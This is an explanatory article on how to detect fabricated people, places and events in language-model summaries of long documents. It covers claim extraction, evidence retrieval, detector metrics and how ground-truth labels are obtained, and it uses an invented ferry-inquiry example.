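# Detecting fabricated people, places and events in summaries of long documents

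## What counts as a fabrication, and why a long source makes it hard to catch

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can condense a novel, a court file or an inquiry report into a page or two. Most of the summary usually comes from the document, but it may also include things the document doesn't, such as a witness who never testified or a quarrel that no chapter contains. The usual word for this is hallucination, which Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Hallucinated text tends to be as fluent as the text around it, so a reader has to check the summary against the source document to catch it. That takes minutes for a news story, but few people will do it for a book.

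### An invented example

In this invented example, a model summarises the official inquiry report on a ferry accident. The report is 120,000 tokens long, or roughly 300 printed pages (tokens are the units in which language models process text). Below are five claims from the summary, where a claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own.

| | Claim in the summary | What the inquiry report contains | Verdict |
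| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Inspector Helen Marsh warned the operator. | No Marsh anywhere | Unfaithful: fabricated person |
| B | Captain Osei refused to sail. | Osei, but no refusal | Unfaithful: fabricated event |
| C | Engineer Lindqvist ordered Osei to sail. | A manager gave the order | Unfaithful: distortion |
| D | The ferry left Bergen, Norway's second-largest city. | Only "Bergen" | Unfaithful, though true |
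| E | The chief engineer reported a leak. | "Lindqvist" reported a leak; her job appears 200 pages earlier | Faithful |

### Faithful and true

A claim is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not it is true in the world. The claim in D that Bergen is Norway's second-largest city is true, but the inquiry report doesn't support it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives a real example. A news article on asylum quotas mentioned a "Mr Juncker", and the machine summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. That was correct, but neither the title nor the first name was in the article. A claim can even be true and contradict its source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which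 is correct but unfaithful to the source.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add true information that isn't in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They argued that such additions are acceptable when they improve the summary, and Cao and colleagues agree. Ji and colleagues are more cautious because nobody can verify the additions from the source.

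How often the additions are true depends partly on how one counts. Maynez and colleagues had people judge each one-sentence summary true or false as a whole, and found over 90 percent of the additions from outside the article to be wrong. Cao and colleagues labelled entities (names, places, dates, quantities) one at a time in 800 summaries. Of the entities absent from the article, 441 were true and 421 were either false or impossible to confirm. One wrong name makes a whole sentence false, which probably explains some of the gap. The summarising models also differed, and both sets of figures are now dated.

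There is a good case for the strict rule when the source is long. Someone who has only the inquiry report cannot tell D from an invention, and excusing D requires a second check against facts outside the report. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, point out that the reference for such a check can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. No such reference exists for the events of a novel. So D counts as unfaithful here, though a reviewer of the flagged claims can still decide to leave it in.

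A summary can be faithful without repeating the document's wording. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases as hallucinations, nor anything a reader can infer from the document. E is therefore faithful, even though no sentence in the inquiry report describes the chief engineer reporting a leak. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a summary correctly mentions three fugitives although the number three appears nowhere in the article. How much inference to allow is a matter of judgement. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) accept a claim when a careful reader would naturally infer all of it without assumptions or outside knowledge.

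### Fabrication, distortion and two older words

A fabrication is a person, place, object or event in the summary that the source does not contain, like Marsh in A or the refusal in B. A distortion misreports something real in the source, as C does by transferring the manager's order to Lindqvist. D is neither, because it attaches a true description to a real place. *LongNovel* (2026), a test set of summaries of Chinese and English novels, makes much the same distinction for events, where an "Event Hallucination" contradicts the source and an "Event Fabrication" has no support in it. An error can be both. If the inquiry report described Osei sailing without objection, B would both invent an event and misreport a real one.

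Much of the literature uses a different pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, whose definitions have changed. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that nobody could infer from it. Ji and colleagues later defined intrinsic output as contradicting the source, and extrinsic output as neither supported nor contradicted by it. The two versions mostly agree, but they can classify the same error differently. One BBC article mentioned both Sadiq Khan and the London mayoralty, and a summary called Khan a former mayor. Maynez and colleagues class that error as intrinsic. But the article does not establish whether Khan had ever been mayor, so the error looks extrinsic under the later definition.

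Bang and colleagues then redefined both terms for large language models. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) follow this usage in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, while Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) keep the older one in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of faithfulness evaluation. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines both senses of "extrinsic" in one definition. Inspector Marsh is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under the 2020 and 2022 definitions and an intrinsic one under Bang and colleagues' 2025 definitions, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to look up the definitions first. The terms "fabrication" and "distortion"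 avoid this problem because both refer only to the source.

### How long is long

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with about three-quarters of an English word, and Firebase's *Count tokens for Gemini models* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. The number of tokens in a text depends on the model and the language. The longest test texts in *LongNovel*, about half of them Chinese, average 100,000 tokens with Qwen3's tokenizer and 140,000 with GPT-4o's.

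A news article is about 1,000 tokens long; the 1,479 articles that Metropolitansky and Larson collected average about 800. A court judgment might have 15,000. Decisions of Germany's highest courts average 10,810 in *CourtPressGER* (2025), with a standard deviation almost as large, so 15,000 is not unusual. A novel has about 120,000. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of machine summaries of 26 recent books of fiction, reports a mean of 121,467 and a maximum of 243,965. Before any checking, reading at 250 words a minute takes about three minutes for the article, 45 minutes for the judgment and six hours for the novel.

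### Presence and absence

One sentence from the inquiry report is enough to show that Osei was the captain, but showing that no Inspector Marsh warned anyone requires checking all 120,000 tokens, because any passage could contain the warning. E is only slightly more complicated because its support consists of two passages 200 pages apart, and finding both is enough to confirm it.

Readers of real books have the same difficulty. In *FABLES*, most of the unfaithful claims concern events or the state of a character or relationship. One annotator rejected a claim with the remark "Patricia never confronts June", which no page can be cited to prove. Kim and colleagues report that annotators could cite no evidence in either direction for 107 of the 3,158 claims.

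Some of these errors are harder to check than others. The passage in which the manager gives the order refutes C, so a checker who finds it can stop, provided nobody else gave the same order elsewhere. No passage refutes A, but a computer can search the whole text for "Marsh" in an instant. B is the hardest to check, because Osei's name appears throughout the inquiry report and a refusal could be worded in dozens of ways, such as the captain "would not cast off" or "told them to find someone else".

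A long source makes fabrications harder to catch because many systems compare a claim with only a small part of it. They split the source into chunks to check one at a time, and retrieve the few most likely to bear on the claim. In one of their tests, Kim and colleagues retrieved five passages of up to 256 tokens each, or about 1 percent of a 120,000-token source. A supporting passage among the five settles the question, but if there is none, the claim may be a fabrication or the retrieval may have missed the right page, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

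Checking every chunk removes that problem but gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly finds support for a fabricated claim in one chunk out of a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* chunks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A news article of 1,000 tokens has about four chunks of 256 tokens, so the chance is 0.4 percent. The inquiry report has 469 chunks, so the chance is 37 percent. This is only a rough guide because real mistakes are not independent (a name like Harsh or Marshall in the text might fool the checker repeatedly). Still, a checker that is nearly perfect on news could miss about a third of the fabrications in a summary of a book.

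Some designs account for the asymmetry by making it harder to reject part of a summary than to accept it. One detector in *LongNovel* first checks each piece of the summary against a limited window of the novel. If the piece scores 2 or less on a scale from 0 to 5, the detector checks it against the entire novel and passes it if it then scores above 2. Metropolitansky and Larson's system works backwards from a summary through the intermediate texts that led to it. When a round finds support, the system follows only the texts that supplied evidence, but when a round finds too little, it moves on to the inputs of every text it just examined, in case the step that selects evidence missed something.

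### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100 claims, of which 10 are unfaithful. These counts are invented too.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful claims | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Faithful claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Recall on unfaithful claims is the share of them that the detector flags, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. Precision on unfaithful claims is the share of flags that are correct, 6 of 15, or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.48. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recall on unfaithful claims (0.60) and the recall on faithful ones (81 of 90, or 0.90), which is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

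This detector's plain accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 87 percent. A program that never flags anything gets 90 percent, although its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its recall on unfaithful claims is zero. Kim and colleagues tested automatic raters on a similarly unbalanced set of 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones, so they report F1 separately for each label. In the table above, F1 on the faithful label is 0.93, and a paper that reported only this number would make a mediocre detector look excellent.

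Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the detector's two recalls stay fixed, precision rises from 0.40 to 0.86 when half the claims are unfaithful. When only one claim in fifty is unfaithful, precision falls to 0.11, or about eight false alarms for every real error caught. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.75 throughout. This matters when interpreting results from test sets such as *LongNovel*, where half of the summaries contain hallucinations by design. A good summariser makes far fewer errors than that, so reviewers will see many more false alarms than they would expect from the test results.

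Error rates also depend on whether a study scores whole summaries, as *LongNovel* does, or single claims, as *FABLES* does. If each of 20 claims in a summary has an independent 10 percent chance of being unfaithful, 88 percent of summaries contain at least one bad claim, so the error rate per summary is a poor guide to the rate per claim. Some studies report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold for flags. In Agnimo and colleagues' setting, it is the probability that an error gets a higher suspicion score than a non-error, and chance is again 0.5.

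### Four families of method

Early measures counted the words a summary shares with a reference text, but Lamsiyah and colleagues report that these measures correlate poorly with human judgements of faithfulness. Four kinds of method have largely replaced them. Matching methods list the names, numbers and relations in the summary and look for each one in the source. Question-based methods turn the summary into questions ("Who ordered Osei to sail?"), answer them from the source, and compare the answers with the summary. Entailment methods use a natural language inference model, or NLI verifier, to score whether a passage entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. LLM judges are large language models prompted to decide whether a claim or a whole summary is faithful, given some or all of the source.

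## Splitting the summary into claims and finding the passages that bear on them

Most detectors split the summary into claims and then search the source for passages that bear on each one. Errors can occur at either stage, before the detector judges any claim. The extractor may drop or reword a fabrication, or the search may return passages that don't show whether the claim is correct.

Suppose the ferry summary contains the sentence "Captain Osei refused to sail, but Engineer Lindqvist ordered him to." The extractor splits it into claims B and C from the example above. To get C, it has to replace "him" with "Osei" and restore the missing verb, because "Engineer Lindqvist ordered him to" is too vague to look up in a 300-page report that mentions many men and many orders.

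### How extractors work

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extractor that passes each sentence to a language model along with some of the surrounding sentences. The model first checks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and rewrites it to remove anything that isn't. For example, it should shorten "In a sobering episode, Osei refused to sail" to "Osei refused to sail".

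Next the model checks for ambiguity, such as a pronoun with no clear referent or grammar that allows two readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If most readers would settle on the same reading given the context, the model writes out that reading. Otherwise Claimify discards the sentence, even if parts of it are clear.

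Finally, the model splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own. It puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", because this context is less reliable than what the sentence states.

According to Metropolitansky and Larson, earlier extractors either ignore ambiguity or assume that the context can always resolve it. The extractor in *VERISCORE* (2024) uses a single prompt to pick out verifiable content, split it and add context. It works on one sentence at a time, with a sliding window of up to three sentences before it and one after. That window can be too narrow if a summary names the captain in its first paragraph and calls him "he" from then on. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar report that the main bottleneck is pronouns separated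 from distant referents, which later show up as false contradictions. A summary of a page or two is short enough to give the extractor whole, which should prevent most of these errors.

Extracting claims from fiction also needs care, because the *VERISCORE* prompt tells the model to ignore unverifiable content, including "fictional stories", and a summary of a novel consists almost entirely of such content. Claimify seems to work on fiction. Metropolitansky and Larson applied it to summaries of 22 books for their VeriTrail experiments, and it produced 734 claims, about 33 per summary.

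### Lost context

A claim can make sense on its own but lack context needed to check it correctly. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulation during a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then find Smith opposing healthcare regulation and reject the claim, although this doesn't contradict the original sentence.

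The opposite error, dropping a detail from a claim, is more dangerous here. If the summary reads "Osei refused to sail on the night of the accident" and the extractor drops the time, a passage about Osei refusing to sail in a storm two years earlier will support the shortened claim. This is more likely with long sources because the same people do similar things many times.

Metropolitansky and Larson measure lost context by its effect on the verdict. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search the web for each version, and compare the results. The verdict changed for about 12 percent of Claimify's claims. For another 7 or 8 percent, both versions had support, but the evidence found for the original did not support the fuller version. Three other extractors did slightly worse.

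Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DNDSCORE* that adding context to a claim puts back other facts that splitting had separated out. "Osei, captain of the ferry that left Bergen on 3 March, refused to sail" contains a job, a port and a date as well as the refusal. If the date is wrong, a verifier may reject the claim even if Osei did refuse to sail. Time and place are worth keeping when they identify the event the claim is about, and the brackets help a reviewer see where they came from.

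### Claims that the extractor corrects or drops

An extractor can also correct an error in the summary that it should have copied unchanged. Given claim C, a model with the inquiry report in its prompt might write "A manager ordered Osei to sail", and the verifier would approve it. Something similar can happen with a famous novel, because the model may have learned the plot in training.

One simple precaution is to withhold the source from the extractor, as *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, so that the source cannot influence the wording of the claims. Another is to have the model copy claims verbatim, as Oukelmoun and colleagues do, but this makes it harder to resolve pronouns and may partly explain why they have so much trouble with pronouns. The prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) is a sensible compromise. It tells the model to extract claims exactly as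 stated, even if they look false, but to replace a pronoun with a name when the text supplies one.

If an extractor silently corrects a claim, the claim no longer follows from the summary, so testing whether the summary entails each claim should expose the change. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, 99.0 percent of Claimify's claims and 99.2 percent of VeriScore's passed. The figure was 89.1 percent for DnD, an extractor that splits sentences and adds context in one prompt. A language model judged the claims, and it disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80. The failure rates give a rough upper limit on how often these extractors silently correct ordinary answers, but there is no comparable figure for summaries of well-known books.

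Omission is the larger problem. The same study broke sentences into small pieces of information and measured the share of verifiable pieces that at least one extracted claim covered. Claimify covered 87.6 percent, DnD 92.2 percent and VeriScore 56.1 percent. *RefChecker* (2024) reports 92.2 percent recall for extraction with GPT-4, based on only 30 manually checked samples.

The verifier can't catch a fabrication that the extractor misses. If the extractor covers 88 percent of the unfaithful statements and the verifier catches 60 percent of those it receives, together they catch about 53 percent. Studies that score verifiers on a ready-made list of claims don't measure this loss. The loss includes sentences that Claimify discards as ambiguous, so it makes sense to have a person check them.

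### Whole claims or smaller pieces

A single sentence can contain several claims that need to be checked separately. "Lindqvist, the chief engineer, reported a leak and ordered Osei to sail" contains at least three. Two of them are faithful, so a verifier that scores the whole sentence may accept it despite the third. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong support for two parts of a claim can hide a contradiction of another. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise found that multi-part claims tended to pass on partial evidence when they were not split.

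Splitting has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson show how "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be reduced to "California exists". Trivial claims like this can lower a detector's precision. If 2 of 20 claims are unfaithful, the detector from the earlier table, which flags 60 percent of unfaithful claims and 10 percent of faithful ones, produces on average 1.2 correct flags and 1.8 false alarms. Adding 40 trivial true claims raises the false alarms to 5.8 if the detector errs on them at the same rate, and precision drops from 0.40 to 0.17. Some claims that look trivial are still worth keeping, such as "Helen Marsh was an inspector", which isolates the invented person.

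Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, ran the most direct test of whether splitting helps. They combined the prompts of three claim extractors with verifiers of different strength, including the fact-checking models AlignScore and MiniCheck. The extractors were VeriScore, which favours verifiable claims, FActScore, which favours very small ones, and Wice. They searched Wikipedia or Google separately for each extracted claim. The table gives balanced accuracy on single claims from Wikipedia (the WICE set) and on whole ChatGPT answers (FELM).

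| Test set and verifier | No splitting | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WICE, AlignScore | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| WICE, MiniCheck | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The gains are at most two points and the losses reach nine. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting mostly helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones. The WICE rows fit that conclusion, but on FELM the stronger verifier also did slightly better with VeriScore's claims.

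Their explanation is a trade-off. Let A(whole) be the verifier's accuracy on the undivided text and A(piece) its accuracy on the simpler pieces. Let e be the chance that a single search misleads it, and E the combined noise from splitting and from several searches. Splitting pays when

A(piece) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e).

With invented values of E = 0.12 and e = 0.05, a weak verifier that improves from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.75 on pieces goes from 0.57 to 0.66 overall. A strong one that improves from 0.88 to 0.92 drops from 0.84 to 0.81 overall. Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e, so the formula explains the pattern but cannot predict when splitting stops helping.

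One experiment varied the length of the text and the number of pieces it was split into. On one-sentence inputs, F1 fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. On nine-sentence inputs, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences.

The kind of error depends on the extractor. In Hu and colleagues' example about a fighter jet, FActScore produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which cannot stand alone, while VeriScore omitted the sentence about what the jet's success depends on. When they had a model review and redo its own splits, balanced accuracy with FActScore on FELM rose from 0.58 to 0.67, so at least part of the harm comes from bad splits and can be undone.

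*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, also found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller models. Each claim became two to four pieces, so checking it took two to four times as much computation. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting hurt performance on numerical claims because some of the sub-questions led the model towards side issues.

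Splitting a claim seems to work much better when each sub-claim gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05 on one dataset when the evidence matched each sub-claim. When the same evidence was repeated for every sub-claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered balanced accuracy by about 0.05 on another. In a long source, finding separate evidence requires a search for each sub-claim, and any of these searches can fail.

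For a summary of a long document, roughly one claim per statement looks like a reasonable default, with further splitting only for sentences that combine several events. Metropolitansky and Larson's VeriTrail splits each claim into sub-claims to guide the search, but gives a verdict only on the claim as a whole.

### Four ways to find the evidence

With the claims in hand, the detector needs something to compare them with. The oldest method still in wide use is keyword retrieval, usually with a formula called BM25. It gives each chunk a score for the words it shares with the claim, and rare words count for more. The weight of a word that appears in *n* of *N* chunks is

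ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)).

BM25 multiplies this weight by a factor that grows with the number of times the word occurs in the chunk. With a common setting, the factor for a chunk of average length is 2.2*f* / (*f* + 1.2), where *f* is the number of occurrences. The factor is 1 for a single occurrence and always stays below 2.2. Longer chunks get a lower factor for the same number of occurrences. The chunk's score is the sum of these products over all the words in the claim, and the verifier reads only the chunks with the highest scores.

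Embedding retrieval compares meanings instead of words. A model turns the claim and every chunk into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts about similar things tend to get vectors that lie close together, so "would not cast off" can match "refused to sail" even though they share no words. But closeness depends as much on what a text is about as on what it says, so a passage in which Osei agrees to sail may be almost as close to the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson tried retrieving between 1 and 30 chunks per claim this way, and 15 worked best on both of their datasets.

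A detector can also skip retrieval and either check the claim against every chunk or give a model the entire source, if the source fits in the model's input. Chunks usually overlap so that a boundary does not split a relevant passage.

The table below compares these options for checking 20 claims against the 120,000-token inquiry report, divided into 469 chunks of 256 tokens. It leaves out the claims and any instructions to the model.

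| Method | Tokens the verifier reads per claim | Tokens for 20 claims | Separate checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, best 5 chunks | 1,280 | 25,600 | 20 |
| Embeddings, best 15 chunks | 3,840 | 76,800, plus 120,000 once to embed the source | 20 |
| Every chunk, no overlap | 120,000 | 2.4 million | 9,380 |
| Every chunk, half overlapping | 240,000 | 4.8 million | 18,740 |
| Whole source, one claim at a time | 120,000 | 2.4 million | 20 |
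| Whole source, all claims together | – | 120,000 | 1 |

Retrieval is at least 30 times cheaper than reading the whole source for each claim. Splitting every claim into three pieces would triple most of these figures. Repeating a 200-token instruction prompt for 9,380 checks adds another 1.9 million tokens. Small entailment models need no instructions and are cheap enough per token to make exhaustive scanning practical. When the whole source is in the prompt, a provider may store the processed text and reuse it for the next claim, which makes it cheaper to ask about claims separately.

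Smaller chunks require more checks per claim, though the total amount of text to check stays the same. Metropolitansky and Larson ran AlignScore on chunks of about 350 tokens and a version of MiniCheck on chunks of about 32,000. At those sizes, checking one claim against the inquiry report would take 343 checks with AlignScore and 4 with MiniCheck.

Oukelmoun and colleagues instead cap the number of chunks. Their system divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks and tests the claim against all 31, whatever the document's length. This works for the news articles of 700 to 800 words in their main test, where the smallest chunks hold about 50 words. At 120,000 tokens, the smallest chunks would hold 7,500 tokens, and the system could easily miss a single sentence about a refusal.

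### Why an empty search is ambiguous

BM25 and embedding retrieval always return the best-matching passages, even when the match is poor, so the results for an event that never happened can look just like the results of a search that missed the right page.

Claim B shows how easily this happens. Suppose "Osei" appears in 180 of the 469 chunks, "captain" in 220, some form of "sail" in 150 and "refused" in only 6. None of those 6 concern Osei; they might describe the operator refusing to release its records or an insurer refusing to pay. The BM25 weights are then about 0.96 for "Osei", 0.76 for "captain", 1.14 for "sail" and 4.28 for "refused".

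Suppose there are two versions of the inquiry report. In one, Osei never refuses anything. In the other, one chunk contains the sentence "Captain Osei told the manager he would not cast off." That chunk shares only "captain" and "Osei" with the claim, so it scores about 1.7, and it could not score above 3.8 however often it repeated those words. If all the chunks are of similar length, each of the six irrelevant chunks containing "refused" scores at least 4.28, so they fill the top five places in both versions.

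The verifier therefore gets the same five chunks in both versions, finds no support, and returns "unfaithful", which is right for the first version and wrong for the second. A minimum score would not help, because the irrelevant passages score higher than the one that supports the claim. Embeddings would probably do better with "would not cast off", but they could also miss a refusal spread over a page of indirect dialogue.

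For claim E, "The chief engineer reported a leak", the search has to find two passages. The one about the leak is easy to find because it shares "reported" and "leak" with the claim. The one that identifies Lindqvist as the chief engineer shares only "chief" and "engineer". If a dozen chunks discuss leaks and several of them mention an engineer, they may well push the passage about her job out of the top five. The verifier then receives a passage in which Lindqvist reports a leak but nothing that identifies her as the chief engineer, so it rejects a faithful claim.

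Good extraction can prevent this failure. If the summary names Lindqvist elsewhere, the extractor can write "The chief engineer [Lindqvist] reported a leak", and the name will help retrieve both passages.

A detector that flags every claim without support will still catch most fabrications, unless the verifier mistakes a nearby passage for support. But it will also flag faithful claims whose evidence the search missed. If 18 of 20 claims are faithful and the search misses the evidence for 15 percent of those 18, the detector will raise 2.7 false alarms on average, compared with 2 real errors, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. The reviewer cannot tell false alarms from real errors using the retrieved passages and has to go back to the source.

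One remedy is to search more widely before calling a claim fabricated. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, do this for AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. They first look for support in the documents that a claim cites, and if they find none, they search everything the system retrieved. If they find support there, they treat the claim as wrongly cited. They count it as fabricated only if both searches fail. For a book, the equivalent is to search a few chunks first and then the whole text.

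### Scanning every chunk and then rereading

RT4CHART, a system by Yu and colleagues, scans everything from the start. It applies retromorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks a program's output by working back from it to the input. Here the output is a summary or an answer, and each claim in it must trace back to evidence in the source.

RT4CHART splits the source into chunks of 25 sentences, with 10 sentences of overlap. For each claim, an LLM judge labels every chunk as entailing the claim, contradicting it, or containing no decisive evidence. A fixed rule then combines the labels. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the claim is labelled "contradicted". If none does but at least one entails it, the claim is labelled "entailed". Otherwise, the provisional label is "not in context".

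The judge then rereads the entire source for each claim and gives the final verdict. If the scan found a chunk that supports or contradicts the claim, the prompt points to it as a hint. Otherwise, the judge searches without a hint. If any claim is contradicted or unsupported, the whole summary counts as hallucinated.

For B, the scan covers every chunk, including any in which Osei "would not cast off". If the scan finds no evidence in any of them, that is much stronger grounds for calling the refusal a fabrication than five irrelevant passages would be. The scan fails on E because no chunk contains both Lindqvist's report and her job, so only the second reading can combine them. Yu and colleagues give a small example of the same problem, in which a claim about extending a free trial depends on three sentences that are never all in the same chunk. The scan labels the claim "not in context",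 and the second reading corrects that to "entailed".

They tested the system on RAGTruth-Enhance, a set of 2,675 machine-written texts whose labels they had partly redone. On the summaries, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision was 0.67, recall 0.83 and F1 0.74. The system missed about one in six hallucinated summaries, and a third of the summaries it flagged were faithful. Results were better for question answering (F1 of 0.81) and for texts written from structured data (0.93). An extractor that read each summary as a whole, instead of sentence by sentence, gave higher precision (0.72), lower recall (0.77) and the same F1.

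The contribution of the two readings is less clear than the design suggests. On a smaller set of 408 answers and summaries, the second reading raised recall from 0.66 to 0.72 with almost no loss of precision. On RAGTruth-Enhance, it raised recall from 0.88 to 0.92 but lowered precision by a similar amount, so F1 stayed at 0.845. A single prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to mark hallucinated passages without using claims or chunks reached an F1 of 0.73 on the smaller set, compared with 0.78 for the full system. Splitting and scanning helped far more with locating errors within the text, raising F1 from 0.08 to 0.40.

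The choice of judge also affects the balance between recall and precision. With a stronger judge, GLM-4.7, recall on RAGTruth-Enhance reached 0.99, but precision fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

All of these results come from sources of dozens of sentences, at a cost of about one cent per text. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, the inquiry report has 4,800 sentences, and RT4CHART would split it into 320 chunks. Checking twenty claims would take 6,400 chunk checks covering 4 million tokens, and the second reading would add 2.4 million.

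The joining rule also becomes riskier as documents get longer. At the error rate assumed earlier, one chunk in a thousand, 27 percent of faithful claims would be wrongly marked as contradicted in at least one of 320 chunks. The second reading would have to overturn each of these errors, despite a hint in the prompt that points to the wrong page. The judge would then have to read all 120,000 tokens reliably, which scanning in chunks was meant to avoid.

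## How true labels are obtained when nobody can reread the source

Measuring a detector's recall and precision requires labels to compare its verdicts with. For a novel, an annotator can need six hours of reading before starting to check the summary. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues say in *Too Long, Didn't Model* that the cost of manual annotation has limited the scale of tests based on novels. To avoid most of that cost, researchers hire people who have already read the book, plant errors in text they believe to be correct, collect matched pairs of true and false claims, or use another model to do the labelling.

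A few wrong labels can badly distort a detector's measured precision and recall. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unfaithful, and the annotator misses 2 of them and marks 3 faithful claims as unfaithful. The labels are then 95 percent correct. A perfect detector flags the 10 unfaithful claims, but only 8 of them are labeled unfaithful, so its measured precision is 0.80. The annotator labeled 11 claims as unfaithful in total, so the detector's measured recall is 8 out of 11, or 0.73.

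### Readers who already know the book

For *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues used the freelance site Upwork to find 14 native English speakers who had already read new books for pleasure, and bought electronic copies of 26 of those books. They wanted new books because a model's training data may include famous novels and published summaries of them. Their rule was fiction from 2023 or 2024, but the final list also includes a work of history, *The Wager*, and two novels from 2020 and 2022.

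In February 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus each summarised every book chunk by chunk, then merged neighbouring summaries until one remained. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The researchers compared 100 of these claims with the summaries and found no added or altered information.

The readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or impossible to verify, explained their choice, and quoted the book where they could. They could search the text on screen by keyword, but the instructions were written for readers who would rarely need to reread it. Readers earned $200 per book for labelling its five summaries, which took about 11 hours. The dataset cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim.

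Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91 percent of its claims faithful, and Mixtral did worst, with 69 percent. Only 4 of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout. All five models date from early 2024 or before, and current ones are much stronger, so the error rates and the mix of errors may have changed.

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the 247 unfaithful claims by type and left out the rest, which needed clarification from the readers. The largest group, 38.6 percent, misreports the state of a character or relationship, such as whether a man's father is pressing him to join the family business. Another 31.5 percent concern events. Causes and effects account for 11.2 percent, as do general statements about the book, and characters' thoughts and feelings account for 7.5 percent.

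They also recorded what it takes to refute each claim. Indirect reasoning is needed for 50.2 percent of the claims, and the book directly contradicts 36.8 percent. The rest depend on subjective judgement (7.2 percent) or on information from outside the book (5.7 percent). A detector that looks for one contradicting sentence would therefore miss many of these errors.

The classification has no separate category for invented people, but they appear in the readers' comments. The electronic books included acknowledgements and author biographies, and some models mixed these into the story. One reader objected that "Clair is not a character in this book". Another complained about a summary that dwelt on the digital age, although the story isn't set in the modern world. The theme's only basis was a mention of the author's social media accounts at the end of the book. Problems of this kind affected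 19 to 35 percent of the summaries from every model except Claude 3 Opus. A name taken from the acknowledgements is hard to detect as an error because a search of the whole file will find it.

Most of the labels depend on one person's memory. For two of the books, Kim and colleagues hired a second reader, who agreed with the first on 91.3 percent of 115 claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62. It is

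(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 77 percent agreement, mainly because most claims are faithful. The readers disagreed on 10 claims. In the full dataset, 7.8 percent of claims are unfaithful, which would be 9 out of 115. There were thus about as many disputes as one would expect unfaithful claims, although some disputes may have been about partial support.

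Individual readers were consistent. For five books, 46 claims from the first summary had an equivalent in the last one, and the reader gave both the same label every time. This shows that the labels weren't arbitrary, but a reader who misremembers a scene will probably mislabel both claims about it.

Outsiders can't easily check the labels either. The readers supplied evidence for every part of their reasoning in only 51.6 percent of the cases examined, and their quotations often lacked the context that someone who hadn't read the book would need.

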